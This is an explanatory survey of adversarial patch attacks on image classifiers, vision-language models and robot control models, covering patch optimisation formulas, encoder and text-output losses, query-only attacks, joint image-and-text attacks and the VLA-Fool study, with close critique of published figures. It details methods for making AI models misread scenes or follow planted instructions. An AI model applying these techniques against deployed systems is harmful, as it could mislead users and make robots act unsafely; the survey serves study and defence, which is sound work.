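# Multimodal adversarial attacks that combine image patches with text or other modalities

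## Adversarial patches and models that read images with text

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, or of the scene in front of a camera, with content chosen to make a machine-learning model err. It can be a sticker, a poster or a rectangle on a screen, and it may be plainly visible. The first patches targeted image classifiers, which assign a photograph one label from a fixed list. Researchers have since used patches to attack vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and produce text or scores for how well the two match, and machines that act on the output of such models. The basic technique is nearly a decade old, but text input gives attackers more targets and more ways to attack.

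Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They believed this happened because a classifier must give one label to a picture containing several things, so it learns to detect the most salient item, and the sticker was more salient to the network than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in as a control, worked much less well.

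### Pasting a patch

A short formula describes what happens to the image:

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * T(p)

Here x is the clean image, p is the patch, and x' is the image the model receives. The mask m is the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The star multiplies pixel by pixel, so patch pixels replace the original ones where m is 1 and the rest of the image stays the same. The transformation T scales, rotates and moves the patch before it is applied, and the mask has to move with it. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) state the attack in this form in *STRAP-ViT*.

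The patch alters only a few of the image's pixels, but the formula doesn't limit how much it can change them. In the older kind of adversarial example, the attacker adds faint noise to the whole image, x' = x + δ, and no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε.

To add noise of this kind, an attacker normally needs access to the image file, whereas a patch can simply be placed in view of a camera. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) also found that when adversarial images were printed and photographed, subtler perturbations were more likely to lose their effect. A patch is sturdier but visible. Brown and colleagues doubted that this visibility hinders the attacker much, because many systems run with nobody checking each input, and a person who does notice the patch may take it for a piece of art.

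### Why a printed patch needs averaging

Whoever pastes a patch into a file picks T. Whoever prints one does not, because the angle, distance and light depend on where the camera happens to be. A pattern optimised for a single arrangement of pixels tends to fail when the arrangement shifts. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the variation inside the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). For a patch, the attacker looks for the p that maximises

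E [ log Pr(target answer | (1 - m) * x + m * T(p)) ]

where E is the average over many images x and many transformations T drawn from a chosen range. In practice a computer draws a few images and transformations at random, pastes the patch into each, works out how every patch pixel affects the probability of the target answer, and nudges the pixels accordingly. Then it draws again. Because the average runs over images too, the result is a universal patch, one that works on pictures the attacker has never seen.

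Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern they had optimised for the label "rifle". In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball optimised for the label "espresso" received that label in 59 out of 100. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. The chosen range is always a guess about real-world conditions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses rotations of up to 20 degrees either way and brightness changes of up to 10%, and training within that range doesn't ensure that a patch will work when it hangs at 45 degrees.

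Printing can also weaken a patch, because inks and camera sensors shift its colours. According to *TRAP* (2026), a patch optimised only digitally generally loses its effect once printed. *TRAP* corrects for this by printing a colour chart, photographing it, and training a small network to predict how each digital colour will come out. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) combines a similar colour correction with a geometric model of perspective, and uses EOT only for variation in brightness and camera noise.

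It therefore matters how researchers tested a patch. In a digital test, they paste it into image files. In a physical test, they print or build it and record it with a real sensor. In a closed-loop test, which can take place in a simulator or a room, the model's actions change what it sees next, as when a robot arm moves and carries its camera along. A paper with "physical" in its title may report only digital tests. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* uses the word to describe the kind of attacker assumed, and the researchers applied every patch digitally. A handful of photographs would add little, because a patch on a wall stays fixed while the camera moves past it. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore proposes evaluating one fixed patch over many controlled views of the same reconstructed scene.

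### From pixels to an answer

In a common VLM design, the image encoder, which turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), is a vision transformer. It first cuts the image into a grid of equal squares. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 yields 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares. Papers also call these squares "patches", so in this literature the word can mean either the region an attacker controls or one of the grid squares that exist in every image, attacked or not. "Image token" is the unambiguous name for the square. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses when it divides the image into "patches" and then replaces some of them with adversarial ones.

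The encoder turns each image token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A projector, which can be as simple as one matrix, converts the resulting vectors to the language model's input size. The language model takes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer word by word. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the general scheme as an encoder for each input, a fusion step and a decoder, and treat each as a separate attack surface. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, have much the same parts (*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025).

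Many VLMs take their encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network turns images into vectors, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, pulling the vectors of each image and its caption together and pushing mismatched ones apart. Images and text therefore share one vector space, where a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". CLIP can classify an image without a fixed list of labels by finding which of several sentences lies nearest to it.

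The shared space helps an attacker in two ways. The target can be any sentence or picture, not only a label. And since CLIP's weights are public and developers build them into other systems, the attacker may already have a copy of part of the target system. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the image encoder and shows a VLM mistaking a military tank for an ambulance. The same image could also fool other systems built on that encoder. The attack uses faint noise rather than a patch, but sharing an encoder exposes systems to both.

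### How a small patch reaches the whole image

A patch may cover only a few image tokens and leave the rest of the picture intact. Its influence spreads through attention, the operation by which transformers mix information between tokens. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows into the first. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the rest. A patch shapes the keys of the tokens it covers. If one of those keys matches every query well, tokens across the whole image draw on the patch.

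Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, built an attack on attention, with an objective that rewards the patch for attracting queries. They placed a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 test images, covering one of 196 image tokens, or about 0.5% of the picture. The accuracy of ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, fell from 85.0% to 0.1%. A patch of the same size lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a convolutional network without attention, from 80.6% to 49.0%.

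In their second experiment, Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, an object detector that uses attention, with a corner patch covering under 0.64% of the image. In the worst case, the detector's average precision, a standard score out of 100, dropped from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the score excluded any box lying mostly on the patch. The detector missed objects far from the patch, whereas Brown and colleagues had expected in 2017 that a detector would report a toaster patch as a toaster and handle the rest of the scene normally. Another version of DETR fell less, from 53.0 to 21.0.

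These results come from conditions that strongly favour the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues had the models' weights, applied the patches digitally, and aligned them with the token grid in the classifier tests. They also note that a patch in the centre might have hurt ResNet50 more. Alignment matters a great deal. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) cites earlier work in which a shift of one pixel sharply reduced success. Shao instead trained universal patches to work at random positions. On a ViT-B model with the same token size, a patch of 80 by 80 pixels forced the chosen label in 97.1% of cases, while one of 48 by 48 did so in 6.7%. The results aren't directly comparable, because forcing a chosen label with a universal patch is a harder task, but the 80 by 80 patch covers about 13% of the image, far more than the earlier 0.5%.

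The language model in a VLM also applies attention, over a single sequence of words and image tokens. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports that as an adversarial image is optimised, attention in some layers shifts until the answer's words draw more on the image than on the question. Deliberately strengthening that shift made the image work across questions the attacker had not seen.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

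An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with only the encoder, as in the tank example, can compute each pixel's effect on the encoder's output but not on the final answer, which is often enough. Others optimise against a substitute model and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't optimised against. Transfer can be poor. Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a phone app they had not trained against, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

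An attacker can also work from the victim model's answers alone. Ai and colleagues blank out one square of the image at a time and measure how much the meaning of the answer changes, to find the most sensitive squares. They then fill those squares with noise and try small random changes, following the ones that move the answer in the direction they want. This takes many queries, and they tested it only on digital images. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes even less, with no access to the model, its inputs or its internal workings. Its attack puts written instructions on objects in the model's surroundings.

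The term "black-box" covers most of this range, from attacks that need thousands of queries to attacks that need none, so the label alone is not very informative. Jain and colleagues tabulate experiments from 65 works on attacks of every kind against multimodal language models, not only patches. Of these works, 36 are black-box, 16 are white-box, 4 are in between and 9 are mixed.

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their control over its inputs. They may be able to change the scene, the image file, the user's text, or some combination of these. In one version of the threat model in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker has the robot model's gradients but can only place a single patch in the camera's view and cannot change the instruction. Attackers who use physical patches usually have similarly limited control. They do not know what the user will ask and cannot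 edit it, so the patch has to work for any question, and EOT has to average over questions as well as angles. Someone who uploads an image to a chatbot and types the prompt controls both inputs, so a success rate measured in that setting is weak evidence of how well a physical patch would work.

Four extensions of the 2017 patch follow from these parts. An attacker can aim the patch at a point in the shared image-text space instead of at a label. They can change a second input along with the image, such as the prompt or another sensor's reading, in a joint attack, which requires being able to alter both inputs. They can put words on the patch for the model to read, as Ling and colleagues do, which researchers call a typographic attack. Or they can have a generative model design the patch to look like an ordinary part of the scene, as in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which uses a diffusion model,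 the kind behind most image generators. Some attacks combine several of these.

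## How a patch misleads a vision-language model through its image encoder

An attacker who can change only pixels has to express the attack's goal as a single number, the loss, which a computer can reduce step by step. As with the toaster sticker, the computer adjusts the patch using the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel of the patch, and repeats this over many images. If the target is a VLM, the computer can also sample a new question each time.

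With a VLM, the attacker also has to choose where to measure the loss. They can compute it from the image encoder's output vectors, without using the language model, or from the text that the language model writes. An encoder loss takes less compute and requires access to less of the model, while a text loss gives closer control over the wording of the answer.

### Losses on the encoder's output

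Let E(x) be the encoder's output for an image x. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks another picture, x_t, that the model should see in place of the real one, and minimises

L = D( E(x'), E(x_t) )

where x' is the image with the patch and D is a distance, such as the mean squared difference. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker drives the output away from that of the clean image:

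L = -D( E(x'), E(x) )

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* uses these two losses to spread noise over the whole image, but the same formulas work for a patch if the attacker updates only the pixels under the mask. The calculation runs through only the encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open VLMs attacked in the paper.

The experiment paired 1,000 photographs with random target photographs, and a separate language model judged whether the resulting descriptions matched. At the lowest noise level, untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B and 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, and stronger noise raised the best targeted rate only to 47%. Random pairs make the targeted test hard, since the attack may have to make the model describe a dog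 in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Even so, the gap is wide enough that an untargeted success rate is a poor guide to whether an attacker can control what the model describes.

With an encoder from the CLIP family, the attacker can target a caption instead of a picture. CLIP compares an image with a caption by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It multiplies each cosine by the logit scale, then applies the softmax function to get probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each scaled cosine and divides each result by the sum of them all. The attacker adjusts the patch to minimise the negative logarithm of the target caption's probability.

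Take an illustrative case with two captions and a logit scale of 100. These are invented numbers, not measurements. A clean photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.22 with the wrong one. The scaled scores are 30 and 22, so

Pr(right) = e^30 / (e^30 + e^22) = 1 / (1 + e^-8) ≈ 99.97%

With the patch in place, the cosines are 0.24 for the right caption and 0.27 for the wrong one. The scaled scores are 24 and 27, and

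Pr(wrong) = e^27 / (e^24 + e^27) = 1 / (1 + e^-3) ≈ 95%

The attacker's loss falls from about 8 to about 0.05, although the image vector's angle to each caption changes by less than four degrees. The patched image's score with the wrong caption (0.27) is still lower than the clean image's score with the right one (0.30). The patch only has to make the wrong caption score higher than the right one, and the logit scale turns the wrong caption's lead of 0.03 into near certainty.

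Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, trained patches with a loss of this kind over the labels of the Caltech-256 photo collection. A 64-by-64-pixel patch made "cake" the top label for 81% of validation images on ViT-B/16, the encoder they trained it on. A 32-by-32-pixel patch did so for 49%.

### Losses on the generated text

To control the wording, the attacker runs the whole VLM and measures how likely it is to write a chosen answer y* when it receives the patched image x' and a question q. Averaged over many images and questions, the targeted loss is

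L = - average of log Pr( y* | x', q )

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the logarithm is a sum with one term for each token of y*. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces y* with the model's original answer and drops the minus sign, which makes that answer less likely. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) averages over images and prompts in the same way, but its attack alters the prompt as well as the image.

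The attacker usually needs the language model's weights and more computing power for this, but can then specify an exact sentence. *Image Hijacks* (2023) tested patches meant to make the open VLM LLaVA produce one particular string. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels in a fixed place, about 7% of the image, succeeded 95% of the time. When the patch had to work in varying places, it needed 160 by 160 pixels, or 51% of the image, to reach 98%. A patch that covers half the image isn't much like a sticker, so the fixed-position result doesn't give a good estimate of what a printed patch could do.

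### Unknown questions and free answers

A VLM's task changes with the user's question, unlike a classifier's, which is fixed. A patch optimised for the question "What is in this picture?" may therefore fail when the user asks how many people are in it.

The text loss above already averages over questions, and *GhostPrompt* (2026) names two earlier methods, CroPA and CIA, that optimise a single image against many prompts. An encoder loss mostly avoids the need for this, because in the common VLM design the encoder processes the image without seeing the question, so the language model receives the same altered vectors whatever the user asks. The answer can still vary with the question. If the vectors resemble those of an ambulance, a question about the vehicle's colour should get the colour of an ambulance, not the word "ambulance". An attacker who wants the model to answer "I don't know" to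 every question needs a text loss.

The answer is also free text, so researchers have to decide what counts as a success. In an example from Iablochnikov and Rogachev, LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of a refrigerator with their "cake" patch on it. The description includes a white refrigerator, a sink and a cup, but also a cake on a plate. The attack succeeded if the target word only has to appear in the answer, but failed if the main object has to be described wrongly.

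Other papers convert the model's answer and the target into vectors and report how similar they are. A similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of attacks succeeded. It is more useful to compare the score with the score for clean images than with zero, because in experiments by Ai and colleagues, answers to clean images already scored between 0.37 and 0.52 for similarity to the target "Unknown".

### A universal patch for image search

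Search engines also use CLIP-style encoders to find the captions nearest to an image or the images nearest to a caption. In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a universal patch to disrupt both kinds of search. The patch covered 38 by 38 pixels, or 3% of the image, and was always in the bottom right corner. They optimised it on 1,000 photographs with 5,000 captions and had full access to the encoders.

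Their method treats captions as if they were the classes of a classifier. Let f_y be an image's score for its right caption and f_l its score for a wrong one. The search returns the wrong caption first once f_l exceeds f_y. If the boundary between the two were flat, the shortest change to the pixels that reaches it would be

r = (f_y - f_l) * g / |g|²

where g is the gradient of f_l - f_y, the direction in which the wrong caption gains fastest on the right one. The boundary is not really flat, so the computer repeats the step until the image has crossed, and goes 2% further for safety. It does this for the ten most similar wrong captions at once, because Zheng and colleagues count a search as correct if a matching caption appears anywhere in the top ten. The computer then adds the change to the shared patch and moves on to the next photograph. About 18 hours on one consumer graphics card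 were enough for 50 passes over the 1,000 photographs.

On the Flickr30k test photographs, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder placed a matching caption in the top ten for 98.9% of images without a patch. The new patch cut that rate to 1.0%, compared with 11.2% for AdvCLIP, the earlier universal patch used as the baseline. The gap between the two patches was much larger when CLIP had to find the image that belongs to a caption. That rate fell from 91.9% to 0.5% with the new patch and to 64.4% with AdvCLIP. With no further training, the new patch also cut the top-ten rate for captions on a second collection, MS COCO, from 84.7% to 0.1%.

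A universal patch can fail to disrupt image search if it moves every image away from a caption by a similar amount, because the images keep their order and the right one still comes first. This problem doesn't arise in caption search. Zheng and colleagues gave this explanation for why one of their training objectives severely degraded caption search but left the right image in the top ten 62% of the time. Their test assumed that the attacker had patched every image in the collection, so these figures don't cover an attacker who can add only a few images to a large search engine.

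Zheng and colleagues then used the same patches to attack CLIP as a classifier. Accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell from 62.4% to 0.12% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and from 90.1% to 10.7% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Random guessing would score 0.1% and 10%, so the patches reduced the model to about chance on both datasets. These results therefore don't support their inference that a dataset with fewer classes is harder to attack because the boundaries between classes lie further from the images.

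### What carries over through a shared encoder

Developers often take a public encoder, freeze its weights and train only the layers they add. Zheng and colleagues built 18 such models on three CLIP encoders and attacked them with their existing patches. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images, accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell from 77.9% to 11.3%. They note that this is not a transfer attack in the strict sense, because the victim model contains the encoder on which they optimised the patch. The attack is still a realistic danger for a company that builds on a public encoder.

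Further training of the encoder weakens the effect. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of BEiT3, a larger model, whose final training used different datasets. A patch optimised on one version reduced how often a matching caption ranked first from 79.0% to 0.2% on that version. On the other version, with its own dataset, the same patch reduced the rate from 96.3% to 4.1%, and the right image still ranked in the top ten for 46.8% of captions.

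The success rate drops much further when a patch is tested on a different encoder. Iablochnikov and Rogachev trained patches on ViT-B/16 and tested them on a larger CLIP model and on SigLIP, which is trained with a different loss. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a cake. The figures are the share of images for which the target became the top label.

| Encoder | Optimised "cake" patch | Ordinary cake picture | Optimised "Homer Simpson" patch |
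|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (used to train the patch) | 81.1% | 17.5% | 84.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 39.4% | 17.1% | 65.3% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 20.7% | 15.1% | 35.0% |

On SigLIP, the optimised cake patch did only slightly better than a picture of a cake. When Iablochnikov and Rogachev counted a success whenever the target appeared among the top five labels, the rates were nearly the same, at 88.7% for the patch and 88.2% for the picture. The encoder may simply have recognised something that looks like a cake. Without the picture as a control, the patch's 88.7% would have looked like excellent transfer.

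Adding randomly cropped and enlarged pieces of the patch to itself during training, so that each part of the pattern had to be useful alone, could improve transfer to another encoder. For patches trained on ViT-L/14 with the target "people", this raised success on ViT-B/16 from 1% to 23% but lowered it on ViT-L/14 from 48% to 14%. The change didn't help with every target, and for "clutter" success fell on both encoders.

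They also tried patches on LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, to see whether an attack on the encoder still works on a full VLM. It might not, because CLIP compares captions with one summary vector per image, while LLaVA gives its language model the separate vectors of the image tokens. The target did appear in LLaVA's answers, but the evidence is weak. They used 25 images, and they give the success rate as around 90% in one passage and 60% in their conclusion. They also write that an ordinary cake picture did as well as the optimised cake patch, yet a figure caption gives the ordinary picture a score of zero. It's reasonable to conclude that patches can carry over from an encoder to a VLM that contains it, but not to estimate how often.

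Similar losses have worked on VLMs adapted to infrared images. The universal patch in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) moves an image's features away from its true category and also disrupts captions and answers. *InfraPatch* (2026) reports targeted success of 86% to 100% in digital tests with full (white-box) access to the models, which is the best case for the attacker. Most existing patches overfit to a single model and fail in black-box settings, according to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on patches that transfer between robot models.

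### Attacks that see only the answer

An attacker who can query the victim model doesn't have to rely on transfer. They can't compute the gradient, but they can estimate it by averaging the random changes that bring the model's answer closer to the target. Two papers from 2026 do this with a similarity-based text loss, but they define "patch" differently.

Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, designed a patch for printing. The attack starts with a picture of something ordinary, such as a dog, and adds a perturbation of at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Two parts of the loss help the patch blend in. The spatial part makes the patch statistically similar to neighbouring regions of the image, and the spectral part keeps its fine and coarse detail in line with the rest of the image. A third part rewards closeness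 to the target text, both for the plain image and for a digitally altered version in which the patch and background are separately rotated, shifted and scaled, and the patch is also bent like cloth. The attacker may query the model up to 10,000 times.

Liu and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, mostly with a patch of 128 by 128 pixels. They don't state the image size, so the share of the image that the patch covers is unknown. When the target answer was "I don't know", the models gave exactly that answer for 84.7% to 87.5% of patched MS COCO images. The three baselines reached 68.3% to 82.5% (CroPA), 71.4% to 78.0% (Anydoor) and 56.7% to 64.3% (MF-Attack). A patch of 32 by 32 pixels still achieved 80.7% on LLaVA-1.5. On the same model, starting from random noise gave 88.2%, against 87.5% when starting from an image of a dog, so the natural appearance lowered the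 success rate very little.

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed patches, stuck them up and took 100 photographs. The rate of exact answers was between 71.5% and 75.7% for "I don't know" and about 70% for a longer, more alarming sentence, a modest loss for a printed patch. They didn't print the baselines, so the evidence of an advantage over earlier methods comes only from the digital tests. The attack also requires thousands of queries to the same model that will later see the patch, so an attacker needs much more than access to a camera's view.

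The patches in HardPatch, a method by Ai and colleagues, are altered grid squares, at most four of the 49 in an image, or about 8% of its area. The method chooses the squares separately for each image and fits the noise to that image, and the squares don't have to be adjacent. An attacker therefore couldn't print such a pattern in advance and leave it in a room, although Ai and colleagues call the design more feasible for real-world use than noise over the whole image.

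Within those limits, the attack raised the output's similarity to the target "Unknown" to between 0.80 and 0.88 on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. With a single altered square, similarity stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 on MS COCO. Under a tighter limit on the noise, HardPatch scored 0.84 to 0.87 on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for Anydoor and 0.70 to 0.73 for the classic adversarial patch of 2017. Blanking out the chosen squares without adding noise produced scores of only 0.46 to 0.48, so the effect doesn't come merely from hiding part of the picture. When Ai and colleagues required the same squares and noise to work on all images, the attack became weaker and needed more queries.

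Ai and colleagues' comparison of access levels gives a rough idea of what the attacker loses without the weights. Two standard white-box attacks scored 0.91 and 0.93, an attack with partial access scored 0.85, and HardPatch scored 0.81 with a stated 150 queries. That query count is hard to believe, because the listed settings call for up to 100 rounds per square with 200 random changes in each. Every change needs at least one answer from the model, so a single square could take 20,000 queries. If a commercial service charges for queries or limits them, that difference could decide whether the attack is practical.

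Ai and colleagues tested two commercial models. On ImageNet photographs, the average similarity to the target was 0.759 for GPT-4v and 0.772 for Claude-3.5. Both averages are below 0.8, the threshold at which they count a targeted attack as successful, although individual images may have passed it. They don't give test dates or exact versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer generations of their models. Liu and colleagues tested no commercial models.

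## Changing the image and the text together

In a joint attack on a VLM, the second input is usually the text. The attacker looks for a changed image x' and a changed text t' that do the most damage as a pair:

minimise L( x', t' )

L is a loss on the model's output, such as the negative log-probability of the answer the attacker wants. Both changes have to stay within limits. The image limit may be the area of a patch or the strength of noise, and the text limit is often the number of words the attacker may replace.

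An attacker who can rewrite the whole request has little use for a patch, since they can ask for something else. A joint attack makes more sense when the attacker controls only part of the text, such as a caption the model reads next to a picture, or when the edits must be small enough for a reader to miss.

### Why words are harder to optimise than pixels

An attack can change a pixel's brightness slightly, so it can alter an image by following the gradient in small steps. This doesn't work directly for text, because a language model looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. The gradient shows which direction to move that vector, but a vector slightly away from the embedding of "red" doesn't correspond to any word.

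Testing every possible edit to the text is impractical. If an instruction has ten tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 320,000 ways to replace one token and 46 billion ways to replace two. Attackers instead use a discrete search that tests only promising edits. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method, uses the gradient to find tokens worth replacing, runs the model on a shortlist of substitutes, and keeps the one that helps the attack most. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it, so the new sentence still reads naturally.

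*Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines BERT-Attack with gradient steps on the pixels. The attack multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients, layer by layer, to score the relevance of every image token and every word. The pixel changes weaken the features with high scores, and the word search starts with the highest-scoring words. The paper describes the two changes as simultaneous, but its printed algorithm finishes changing the image before it starts on the words.

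The attacker can instead add a continuous vector to the text's embeddings and optimise it by gradient, just like the pixels. The resulting embeddings usually match no real sentence, so the attacker must either be able to insert vectors directly into the model or round them to the nearest words and lose some of the effect.

Joint attacks also take more computing, because each step may involve both encoders and the layers that combine their outputs. *PHANTOM* (Khodadadi, Dore and colleagues, 2026) cites this computing demand as a reason for publishing 47,524 ready-made attack samples. These samples are jailbreaks, meant to draw harmful answers from a model, rather than patches.

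### How two changes can cancel

An image attack and a text attack that each succeed alone can cancel each other out when combined. Suppose the vectors of a photograph and its caption point in exactly the same direction, so their cosine is 1. An image attack that turns the photograph's vector by 60 degrees lowers the cosine to 0.5, as does a text attack that turns the caption's vector by 60 degrees. If both attacks turn their vectors in the same direction, the vectors line up again and the cosine returns to 1. If they turn them in opposite directions, the vectors end up 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of -0.5.

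A loss computed on the changed image and text together can distinguish these outcomes. Alternating updates adjust the pixels with the text fixed, then search for better words with the pixels fixed, and repeat. Simultaneous updates change both inputs at once using the gradient of one loss, so they require a continuous form of the text. Either way, a pair whose changes cancel out gets a poor score, and the search moves away from it. The search may still settle on words and pixels that suit each other when a very different pair would do more harm.

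According to Guan and colleagues, Co-Attack, an early joint method, attacked image and text together to avoid this kind of conflict. VLATTACK instead attacked the image first and replaced words only if that failed. Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) used the alignment between images and texts to improve transfer between models. Guan and colleagues objected that researchers had mostly tested such attacks on image and caption search, which is weak evidence about tasks that need reasoning. They tested question answering and spatial reasoning, but on models that pick an answer from a fixed list (3,129 answers for question answering). They found that the text strongly influenced how these models combine their inputs, and that larger models were not clearly more robust.

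### VLA-Fool

A robot can't tell which bowl to pick up unless its instruction matches its camera image. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLA-Fool, a set of attacks built around this match. The attacks target OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on LIBERO. LIBERO is a collection of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites: Spatial, where the robot must tell objects apart by position; Object; Goal; and Long, whose tasks have several stages. Each task had five trials of up to 200 control steps, and a trial counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the original task.

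The cross-modal attack in VLA-Fool maximises this loss:

L = average over all i and j of | cos(p_i, w_j) - cos(p'_i, w'_j) |

Here p_i is the vector of image token i, w_j is the vector of word token j, and primes mark the same vectors after the attack. In an invented example, the attack lowers the cosine between the image token that shows a bowl and the word "bowl" from 0.30 to 0.05, which adds 0.25 to the sum. A pair that rises from 0.05 to 0.30 adds the same amount, because the formula uses the absolute value of the change. The attacker disrupts the overall matching between words and parts of the picture without choosing what the robot should do instead.

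The formula compares each word with the word in the same position after the attack, so it only makes sense if the instruction keeps its length. Yan and colleagues mention a second term that measures how far the robot's action deviates, but the printed formula doesn't contain one, and they later describe the attack as purely maximising the mismatch.

They also attacked the text and the image separately. For the text, they used GCG and four gentler variants that allow only certain replacements, such as a vague "it" for a named object or one colour for another. They also placed misleading or meaningless strings before or after the instruction, which requires no access to the model. For the image, they tried several kinds of noise and two kinds of adversarial patch. The object patch looks like a small item in the scene, and the arm patch sits on the robot's arm or gripper. They optimised both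 patches to push the robot's action as far as possible from the correct one.

| Change to the input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based text change (GCG) | 73.81% | 80.00% | 88.10% | 75.00% | 79.23% |
| Random code added to the instruction | 69.05% | 76.67% | 100% | 83.33% | 82.26% |
| Object patch | 64.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% | 94.6% | 75.4% |
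| Arm patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.19% | 96.67% | 83.33% | 83.30% | 84.87% |

The four averages for the cross-modal attacks range from 95.56% to 100%. (The object patch's four rates actually average 75.8%, slightly more than the printed figure.)

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white without any optimisation, caused more failures on average than the object patch, which was optimised with full access to the model. Random code also did slightly more damage than GCG. This OpenVLA model seems fragile in general, so a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that an attack is clever. The table doesn't include a blank patch of the same size on the robot's arm, which would have been a useful control because the arm patch may do part of its damage just by covering the gripper or looking unfamiliar.

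The failure rates for changed instructions are also hard to interpret. If the attacker changes "red" to "blue" and the robot correctly picks up the blue object, the trial still counts as a failure. On the Spatial tasks, Yan and colleagues found that failures became more common as the altered instruction differed more in meaning from the original. They see this as a sign of growing misalignment between image and text, but a robot that followed every instruction perfectly would produce the same pattern.

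### Is the combination stronger than its parts?

Cross-modal attacks with failure rates of 95.56% or more look much stronger than a text change at 79.23% or an object patch at 75.4%. But two unrelated attacks also cause more failures together than either does alone. If they act independently, the robot succeeds only when it survives both:

1 - (1 - 0.7923) * (1 - 0.754) = 94.9%

The average over all the cross-modal attacks is 97.5%, only 2.6 points higher than expected if the image and text attacks acted independently. Calculating the expected rate for each suite and then averaging gives 95.0%. On the Long tasks, cross-modal attacks reached 96.7%, slightly below the expected 98.7%. The arm patch alone causes every trial to fail, so adding text cannot raise its failure rate.

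The calculation depends on how often the robot fails with no attack, and Yan and colleagues don't report those rates. They say only that success on the Spatial tasks is stable and that other tasks already have lower completion rates. If the robot fails 20% of the time anyway, both single-attack rates include those failures, and the formula above counts them twice. Correcting for this lowers the expected joint rate to 93.6%, which leaves somewhat more room for synergy. The number of runs is also unclear, because most of the rates for Spatial and Goal tasks are multiples of 1/42, but five trials per task would not normally add up to 42. With about 40 runs, a gap of 2.6 points is a difference of one run.

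The results aren't directly comparable, because the cross-modal attack has its own loss. It also may not use the same patches, since its formula allows any change to the image.

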